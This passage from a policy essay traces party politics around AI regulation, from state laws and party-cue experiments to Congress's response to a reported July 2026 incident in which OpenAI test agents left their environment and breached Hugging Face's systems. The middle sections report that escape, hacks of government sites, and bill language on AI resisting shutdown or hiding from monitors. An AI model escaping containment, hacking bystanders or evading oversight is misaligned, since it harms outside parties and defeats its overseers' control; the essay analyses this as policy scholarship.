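Most of the remaining Republicans, 53 percent, wanted the government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8 percent wanted companies to regulate themselves, an option no Democrat chose. The widest gaps in the table concern the police and the armed forces, which the parties disagreed about long before anyone proposed using AI there.

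A statistical summary of twelve of the questions gave a similar result. The pattern that explained the most variation, 53.9 percent, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and had little to do with party. A second pattern, which explained 21 percent, was related to party.

These figures come from a small sample. About a third of the offices were Democratic, so the 67 percent of Democrats who preferred formal regulation amount to about 29 people. A sample this size would usually miss a real gap of ten points between the parties, so finding no significant difference is not strong evidence that they agree. Legislators who answer an email about AI also probably care more about the issue than those who don't.

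*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed city and county officials in 2022 and 2023, also supports the distinction between general worries and specific rules. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of stronger antitrust enforcement and of regulations on how organisations deploy AI, and the gap did not clearly change between the two years. Party therefore already predicted these officials' opinions on specific rules before most voters had used a chatbot.

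### Idaho drops the word "bias"

Jacobson and colleagues then looked at the 19 laws specifically about AI that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most created a study group, added staff or encouraged innovation, while six imposed regulation. They left out Alabama's regulatory law because the state had published too little about it, and studied the other five as four cases: one in Idaho, one in Illinois that covers two laws, and two in Colorado.

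Idaho's 2019 law deals with pretrial risk assessment programs. Courts use them to estimate, from a defendant's record and circumstances, how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. A judge may then release low-risk defendants without bail. As first written, the bill required proof that such a program was free of bias.

That requirement met objections in committee. One representative denied that the programs treated people differently by nationality. A speaker for Idaho's criminal defence lawyers, who might have been expected to support the bill, said that the existing bail system already discriminated against people without money and that the bill was "a solution in search of a problem" that would delay reform. Some also doubted that anyone could prove a program free of bias.

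Representative Chaney, the bill's Republican sponsor, then complained instead that nobody could tell how much weight a program gave each factor. The bill left committee on a narrow vote, and Chaney offered to work on amendments. The amended bill dropped the requirement to prove the absence of bias but still required all documents about the programs to be open to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. A Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

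The sponsor also argued for the bill on grounds other than criminal justice. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The case interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it suggested a general problem with how the state used software. In closing, Chaney spoke of a culture that no longer notices what technology does to constitutional rights.

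Still, the change of wording does not fully explain the unanimous vote. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, helped write and amend the bill, and its director testified for it. Those companies lose business whenever a court releases someone without bail. Jacobson and colleagues call this a disrupted industry, meaning an established business threatened by a new use of AI, and argue that such industries can persuade Republicans to support regulation. Idaho's Republicans heard the case for openness from both civil-liberties advocates and a business lobby, and it's hard to say how the vote would have gone without the lobby.

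### Illinois asks about race

In 2019, Illinois passed a law requiring employers that use AI to analyse video job interviews to tell applicants and get their consent. The bill went through its House committee without debate, and on the floor a Republican representative called it "a good, you know, personal protection bill". Businesses had little reason to object, since telling applicants about a tool implies that the tool is acceptable. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, saw this as a danger because notification might give employers cover without doing anything about discrimination.

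Two years later the legislature considered an amendment for employers that let AI alone decide who gets an in-person interview. These employers would have to report to a state department the race and ethnicity of their applicants, interviewees and hires. The amendment carried no penalties. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water" and pointed out that employers would not have to file an application, pay a fee or get a certificate. It passed, but a small group of Republicans voted no in each chamber. Some legislators thought that even a reporting requirement alone burdened small businesses too much.

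This case has the weakest evidence of the four. A few dissenting votes fall well short of a party split. The sponsors' amendment both raised the subject of race and replaced a notice with a reporting duty, and nobody can tell from one vote which change the dissenters objected to.

### Colorado votes twice

Colorado is the best comparison because it considered two AI bills in successive years. The 2021 bill required insurers that set prices using algorithms and outside data to test their systems for unfair discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for sweeping exemptions, while twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it. No academic testified. The debate turned to how much racial discrimination existed in insurance and whether markets or regulators would address it better,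 and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

The 2022 bill paused new purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools, set interim rules for the systems and created a group to develop permanent ones. Jacobson and colleagues count it as hard regulation, and it was arguably tougher than the insurance law, which relied on companies to test themselves. Yet Republicans split, and some who had vocally opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

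Among the witnesses, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the bill, mostly about errors and bias in the technology. A security-industry association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 that had little lobbying experience, opposed it. The technology's users were divided. A representative of the state's police chiefs supported a pause until there were rules they could trust, while the director of a police data-sharing group argued that lawful use would improve public safety. Republicans who normally listen to business and the police got no consistent message from either group.

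The bill covered schools as well as policing. Jacobson and colleagues see this as subsystem shopping, because worries about children's faces in a school database do not follow the party lines of a debate on crime. Race came up again, but as one concern among several.

The tougher of these two bills, on facial recognition, drew more Republican votes, which is evidence against a simple rule that soft measures unite the parties and tough ones divide them. It probably mattered that the insurance law applied to private companies with a strong trade lobby, while the facial recognition law applied mostly to government, whose powers many Republicans are glad to limit. Two votes can't settle whether this explains the difference, but Idaho's law also concerned a public use of AI.

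### Agreement that may not last

Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties support the same weak rule for conflicting reasons. Democrats may accept it because they expect to add to it later, while Republicans may accept it because they expect it to head off anything stronger. The disagreement then surfaces with the next bill, as it began to in Illinois.

They also expect AI companies to learn to lobby in all fifty states, which some have already begun to do. They expect the industries that AI disrupts to adapt or disappear, which would remove one reason for Republicans to support regulation. Unknown risks, on which both parties had been willing to listen to academics, would become specific harms to specific people. Each of these changes would remove some of the freedom that early sponsors had.

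AI has not fully acquired party sides. *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes state legislators of both parties as still cooperating on AI in the 2026 session, while partisan divisions held up Congress. Using data on state AI legislation, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) found that a legislator's own party and ideology played a growing role, but that one-party control of a state's government did not explain which states adopted such laws. In a podcast interview, the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi added that party alignment helps to shape where consumer protection and economic development laws appear. This fits the idea of placement, in that the parties may each pass AI laws while meaning different things by AI policy.

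Jacobson and colleagues examined only laws that passed, so their cases cannot show how often a trigger stops a bill. They argue that the same forces must operate in failed bills, where they are harder to observe, and they may be right. But studying only enacted laws also affects the comparison between cases. Democrats controlled Colorado's legislature and could pass the insurance bill without Republican votes. If each party had controlled one chamber, the bill would probably have failed, and a study of enacted laws would have left it out. Party conflict is therefore easiest to see in enacted laws when one party can pass them alone. Kim's *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* collects the full text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025, and a collection like that is a better place to look for party conflict over failed bills.

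### When a president takes a side

In the state cases, nobody in high office had told legislators what their party thought, the way presidents do. *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), by the political scientist Frances Lee, examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties disagreed more on issues that a president championed.

Lee's explanation rests on interests more than beliefs. Voters see the president as a party's leader, so the president's success improves the standing of everyone in that party, and failure hurts them all. Senators of the other party gain little from helping a presidential initiative succeed and may be hurt by it at the next election. They have a reason to vote no even if they would have liked the same bill from an obscure colleague. If a president adopted the Port Ellery testing bill and named it in a speech to Congress, a vote for the bill would also become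 a vote for the president's record, even though its text had not changed.

One objection is that presidents pick issues that already divide the parties. Lee tests this in an appendix to a later book, *Beyond Ideology* (2009), by examining whether polarization on a topic makes presidents more likely to put it on their agenda. Voting records cannot answer the question as cleanly as an experiment would, because nobody assigns issues to presidents at random. Still, presidential involvement could plausibly divide the parties over AI in particular. A president's statement can create party sides on a subject that has no fixed ones, whereas it adds little to the division over abortion or taxes, where every senator's position is well known. This is one reason President Trump's remarks on AI get so much attention.

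Presidential support is the surest way for advocates to get a bill onto the agenda, but by Lee's account it loses votes in the other party. Whether advocates should seek it depends on how many of those votes the bill needs.

### Do voters follow?

When politicians divide over an issue, they send cues about where their party stands, and researchers have run experiments to test how far supporters follow them. Typically, everyone reads the same description of a policy, but the party said to support it varies at random. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a harsh welfare plan. Liberal students backed the harsh plan if they read that Democrats supported it, and conservative students backed the generous one if they read that Republicans did. Both groups believed they had judged the plan on its contents.

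In their 2013 article *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus studied what happens when people receive arguments as well as party cues. They used two real issues, oil and gas drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the United States as children. Participants read arguments for and against, which earlier tests had rated as strong or weak. Some participants read nothing about the parties. Others learned which side each party tended to take, and read either that the parties were not far apart and had members on both sides, or that the divide was stark and most members stood with their own party.

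When the parties were described as closer together, people moved towards whichever side had the stronger argument, even when their own party leaned the other way. When the parties were described as further apart, people followed their own party, gave much less weight to the strength of the arguments, and were more confident in the opinions they reached. The descriptions differed only in the distance between the parties, and each party took the same side in both. The finding suggests that an early disagreement, like the one in Illinois, need not stop voters from weighing arguments about AI, but could do so once people believe that the parties stand far apart.

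Later work suggests that party cues have smaller effects outside the laboratory. In two large experiments, reported in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) found that information about a policy weakened the effect of party cues, but careful thinking alone did not. Telling people to reflect harder will therefore not help much if they know nothing about the proposal. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, tested cues in actual news reports, which usually contain more information about a policy than invented vignettes do, and found that most people's opinions barely moved.

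Ma and Miles (2025) varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical trade agreement and found that support fell significantly if a person's own party opposed the agreement or the other party favoured it. People who received these unwelcome signals were also more likely to look for more information. A party may therefore be able to stop a new policy just by opposing it.

AI probably resembles the invented policies more than the familiar ones. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, and found that fewer than a quarter of the comparison group knew that chatbots like ChatGPT work by prediction. If information weakens party cues, a public this uninformed should be fairly easy to lead. They also found that American and European parties hardly mentioned AI in their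 platforms and social media posts, which left voters few cues to follow. They suggest that parties are slow to commit themselves because it is uncertain who will gain and who will lose.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which some readers see an AI proposal labelled Republican and others see it labelled Democratic. Battiston and colleagues had participants read political statements about AI, but the speakers were fictitious and had no party, so the experiment tested the message. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) comes closer. It found that a chatbot was less able to persuade people who had learned it was politically biased, but the label applied to the chatbot, not to a law about AI. A trial registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, due to finish in November 2026, asked participants to think about AI through different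 parts of their identity, such as their economic position, and then to divide $100 among four organisations that deal with AI's consequences. The trial concerns identity more than party endorsement.

Polls give a rougher indication. After the 2024 election, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent answered "about the same", a larger share than for any other issue in the survey, so neither party had a clear advantage on the subject. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats also had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but that these views diverged under an administration that made AI a priority. By May 2026, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year.

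The timing is what party cues would predict, but they were not the only influence. Axios (2026), which sponsors the poll, suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured Republicans, and notes that younger voters lean Democratic and fear for the entry-level jobs they are about to apply for. Recent graduates who dislike AI for that reason don't need a party leader to prompt them.

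## What followed the Hugging Face breach of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The damage was modest. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence of changes to the public models it hosts. Still, members of Congress from both parties kept citing the breach for months. During that time the president, congressional leaders and several Republican dissenters all took positions on AI risk, so we can follow the early stages of party coding almost week by week.

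### A bill that was already written

By July 13, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had a complete draft of a bill that would let the federal government order companies to shut down dangerous AI systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. On July 23 Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as a reason to pass it. The breach therefore can't have inspired the bill. Lieu already had a proposal when the problem appeared, as Kingdon would expect of a policy entrepreneur.

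An episode in June probably had more to do with the draft, because the government took a product offline with a law meant for something else. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from Anthropic, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. Rep. Ted Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the department had had to "awkwardly use an export law", and offered the bill as an answer to both incidents.

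The sponsors made arguments suited to each party. Lieu talked about catastrophic harm and AI that resists human intervention. Moran said that AI would keep advancing "and it should", and called human control a matter of stewardship. Mark Beall, who runs the advocacy group The AI Policy Network, argued that cars can go fast because they have brakes. The supporters listed by Lieu's office were all advocacy groups, with no AI companies among them.

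Opponents responded within a day. The conservative site Townhall ran *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), whose headline warned that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The charge concerns the kind of rule a bill proposes, which Jacobson and colleagues identified as one of the partisan triggers. Moran's support probably made the charge harder to turn into a party line.

On the same day, Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida introduced another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require the largest AI developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents, with lighter duties for smaller firms, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for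 advanced AI* (2026). This bill also predated the breach in substance, as Obernolte and Trahan had published an earlier version in June.

### What the kill switch bill would cover

The bill would apply to few companies. Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an AI system counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Its operator counts if it offers the system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Such a company would have to keep the ability to cut off users, stop the system from running, or shut it down altogether. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. An incident is covered if the system does any of the following:

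- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- acts in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million
- hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

In response to such an incident, the homeland security secretary could order anything from restrictions on some accounts to a complete shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The penalty would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the law and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that just met the $500 million revenue threshold would owe that much in 25 days.

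Townhall's "on a whim" is an exaggeration, because the secretary must first determine that a covered incident has happened, and the response must be proportionate. But a company would have to obey the order while contesting it. It could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, and the request would automatically fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

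It is unclear whether the breach that helped to publicise the bill would have triggered it. The bill's four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it began in a test of the kind the bill exempts.

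A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it. That argument is reasonable, but the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. At least one of the models involved was also unreleased, and the bill covers only technology that a company makes available to others. The revenue test, read literally, is also a problem because a model that went on sale this year earned nothing last year. The department could fix some of this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year. Roll Call reported that the department's cybersecurity agency would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's text gives it no power over the definition of an incident.

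There is a good reason to exempt tests. Companies look for dangerous behaviour by provoking it, and they might look less hard if each discovery meant a report to the government and a possible shutdown order. An exemption limited to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would have protected testing while leaving the Hugging Face breach covered by the bill. Lieu and Moran kept the broader exemption when they introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The breach had become a symbol, in Birkland's sense, attached to a proposal that already existed.

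The bill would also exempt companies' incident reports from public-records laws. Lieu's office said that reporting would let people "learn from failures instead of only hearing about them after the fact", but those people would mostly be officials. The secretary would have to tell Congress about an incident only after issuing an emergency order. If the law worked as written, officials might know about the next breach weeks before voters did, which would make the breach less likely to become a focusing event.

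### A second alarm in September

Lieu continued to press the issue through the summer. On August 6 he told CNBC that the bill had to pass in 2026 because advanced models were carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). OpenAI's later disclosures also involved government websites, extending the list of victims beyond the AI industry.

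In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models low-risk.

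A resignation harms nobody, so it doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, though it fits Kingdon's looser one. The resignation may have moved Congress more than the breach did. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the sudden interest in mid-September to warnings from the industry. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) also traced several new bipartisan efforts to the week after current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out.

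Politicians used both alarms at once. In September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make the Energy Department test the most advanced AI systems. The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2026, when they wrote to Senate leaders asking for a vote. Extinction was the news that week, but they argued in the letter that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger to the country's computer networks. Nobody can say how much effect the breach or Coxon would have had without the other.

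Republican leaders were unmoved. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police" and that a halt to development would cost the country its lead over China. On September 14 President Trump went further and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. His post compared it with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, disputes in which most Republican politicians had taken his side. The comparison gave Republicans a clear party cue that worrying about AI was a Democratic position.

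Some Republicans ignored it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina senator about to retire, rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted industry to write the first rules. Hawley kept demanding a vote. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was still working with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill whose text they had not released, but he doubted that it would advance. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect any proposal to come to a vote soon. Democrats were not united either. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed a light federal standard, particularly one that overrode state laws, while Trahan's bill would have overridden many of them.

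Bullis counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate that week (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). McDaniel found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before, but expected legislation to move slowly (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). The House left soon afterwards for a recess that lasted until after the November elections.

### The hearing on rogue agents

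Hawley held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on September 30 without waiting for the Commerce Committee. He used a Senate subcommittee he chaired, which was responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Political scientists would call this venue shopping. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation that the company had received only the Friday before.

Nobody at the hearing seems to have disputed that the agents had broken into other people's systems, but the senators disagreed about what to conclude from it.

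Hawley wanted to treat AI as a product. He argued that if a company recklessly makes an AI that shuts down a hospital's emergency room, the company should pay. Liu (2026) quotes him in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*: "If you break it, you pay for it." In Deborah Stone's terms, "rogue AI" suggests an accidental cause, whereas Hawley's comparison attributes the harm to the manufacturer's carelessness. His approach would need no new regulator, since courts already decide such cases.

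Before the breach, Senator Josh Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin had proposed to class AI systems as products in law, and Hawley's office compared them with a defective toy car that injures a child. After the breach, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals specifically with hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that the bill would amend the main federal law against computer crime. People who operate an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

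That is a weaker rule than "you break it, you pay for it", because somebody must still prove recklessness or a lack of reasonable care. One witness, the Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm, wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, so that a developer would pay for those harms even if nobody could show it was careless. He also warned that criminal law depends on intent, which is hard to find when software carries out the break-in. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California over the breach, asking for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

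Democrats mostly asked for mandatory standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that voluntary commitments could turn out to be "empty declarations". AI executives had signed a set of them at the White House the day before. Blumenthal promoted the Energy Department bill that he and Hawley had written. It would require the department to set up its testing programme within 90 days, and would fine companies that refused to cooperate at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

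Most of the other Republicans returned to the subject of China. Rick Scott of Florida said that its Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa predicted that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared the worry and said that it left policymakers "between a rock and a hard place."

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, responded to them by asking whether a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would really let rogue agents loose in an economy it controls so closely. That is a good reply to the idea that China will accept any danger to get ahead, but it doesn't fully answer Ernst, because Beijing could keep tight control over AI at home and still build more powerful systems than American companies. The China argument would fail only if Chinese controls slowed development about as much as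 American ones, and Gallego offered no evidence on that.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. The hearing also suggests that support for liability crosses party lines. Durbin and Murphy, both Democrats, co-wrote Hawley's bills. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that on October 7 Trahan announced a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Senators divided more sharply over whether to pass any binding law, which some feared would slow the country down. Nearly all Democrats wanted binding law, while Republicans were split.

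### From "hoax" to deadlines

Trump's statements on AI changed a good deal between September and December, but his view of who should control it changed less. In June his administration had taken two of the world's most advanced models offline, at least for foreigners. On September 14, the day of the "hoax" post, he denied the need for new law while claiming plenty of power for himself, writing that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president and that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

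On September 29 AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that included adopting "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the accord "morally binding". The same day, an executive order directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", without changing the legal definition, according to Arnold & Porter (2026), *What's In A Name?* On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

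In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" to manage, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

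Republican voters and legislators who looked to the president for a cue would have had trouble following him, because he dismissed the danger as a hoax in September and by December the government had set dates for audits to guard against it. Frances Lee's research on the Senate suggests that presidential involvement pushes the other party into opposition, and Kim's scorn for voluntary commitments looks like a mild example of this. But Democrats objected that the Accord was too weak, so the president could win some of them over by going further. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had asked for independent auditors in July, and by December the White House wanted them too.

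It is unclear whether the breach caused the shift, because the White House acted after the breach, the later hacks, Coxon's resignation and weeks of pressure from members of its own party, and an election took place during the same period. The new arrangements also depend on the people who made them, since no statute backs the Accord. A company that missed the December deadline would have broken a promise to the president, but the Accord did not make that illegal.

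### Where the bills stand

Neither chamber of Congress had passed any of the main proposals by December 4, 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main idea | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department tests advanced AI | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Hawley (R), Durbin (D) | AI systems count as products in liability law | Introduced before the breach, no vote |
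| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Companies must be able to shut systems down, and the government can order it | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and others | Transparency, audits and incident reports | Introduced July 23, and Trahan has outlined a tougher version |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Innovation and accountability | Text unreleased in mid-September |
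| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Liability for hacking by agents | Introduced around October 1, no vote |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan (D) | Easier lawsuits by third parties | Announced October 7, no vote |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Licences for advanced models | Announced in early December, no vote |

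The breach clearly drew attention, and bills followed, but no law did, so there is no lasting policy to assess. The breach also had less influence on the bills than their dates suggest, because the first four in the table and the Thune–Klobuchar bill either existed before July or grew out of earlier proposals.

The later bills show more of the breach's influence. Hawley's toy car injured the child who played with it, but Hugging Face was a bystander, since it was not OpenAI's customer in the test that went wrong. After the breach, sponsors began to write protections for bystanders into their bills, including the CLAIM Act's provisions on third parties and Hawley and Murphy's provisions on hacking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders.

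Sponsors have also converged on putting an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Older bills gave the job to the Energy Department or Homeland Security, but Trahan argued in September that it belonged in Commerce, where the public could see it. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would all create a regulator there with power to block dangerous models. The choice of department affects which policy subsystem handles the bills.

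The bills have become more ambitious, but cooperation between the parties has not clearly grown. Each of the July House bills had a Republican and a Democrat as lead sponsors. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues consider the most serious, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Part of the reason may be a dispute over state laws, which his version would have limited and the new one would mostly leave alone. Hashim and colleagues, who clearly want strong regulation, treat the new bills as great progress. But a bill's text can also become stronger because its sponsors no longer need the other party's agreement, and without votes nobody can tell whether that has happened here.

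These bills will expire if they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that his could pass in the remaining weeks. If it doesn't, he can try again as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party will control. He would still need 60 votes in the Senate, as most legislation does, and either the signature of a president who opposes "robust regulation" or enough votes to override his veto.

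The strongest bill, the SAFE AI Act, would also be slow. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other rules would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those rules would take effect in July 2028, at the end of the two years that Birkland allows for judging an event.

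## Why did harms to children and sexual deepfakes win support from both parties?

Congress passed none of the bills that followed the Hugging Face breach, but fourteen months earlier it had enacted the Take It Down Act of 2025, a law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. Only two members of the House voted against it. Companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship or role play, have caused almost as little party conflict. A Senate committee voted 22–0 to ban them for minors, and attorneys general of both parties have taken action against the companies that make them.

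### Two families go to court

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, that February. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. Character.AI settled with Garcia and several other families in 2026, so no jury decided whether its chatbots had caused a death.

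Few people outside the families knew of these deaths when they happened, so neither was a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The lawsuits drew public attention to them on a specific date, much as the parliamentary report did for the Dutch benefits scandal. The lawsuits also quoted the chats, so anyone could read what a chatbot had written to a teenager, whereas Dutch parents could not see why a risk model had picked them out.

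On September 16, 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Six weeks later, Hawley, Blumenthal and three other senators introduced the GUARD Act at a press conference with bereaved parents, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The bill would ban AI companions for anyone under 18 and require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human. According to K-12 Dive, it would also require age checks for all chatbot users and set criminal penalties of up to $100,000 per offence for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit content with minors or encourage violence.

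Hawley and Blumenthal both blamed AI companies. Blumenthal said they were in a "race to the bottom". Hawley told Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, that no profit justified "the deliberate taking of a child's well-being" and that the companies knew what was happening. This is close to what Deborah Stone calls a story of intentional cause. Both senators could make this argument without discussing the size of government or race, issues that had divided state legislators in other AI debates.

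The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on April 30, 2026, despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The version in Bill Sponsor's *S. 3062* (2026) lists 13 Democratic and seven Republican sponsors. The bill went on the Senate's calendar on May 11, but the Senate had not voted on it by early December. The day after the senators introduced the bill, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month.

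California also acted sooner. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, introduced a companion chatbot bill in January 2025, after Garcia's lawsuit but before Adam Raine's death. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors, every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. Only four legislators voted against the final text. By then, Padilla had dropped a ban on the reward techniques that keep people coming back, and some children's advocates had withdrawn their support. On the day he signed the bill, Newsom vetoed a stricter one because it might have kept minors from using chatbots at all.

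New York later passed the kind of law Newsom had feared. In June 2026 its legislature voted unanimously to ban companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

### Forty-two attorneys general

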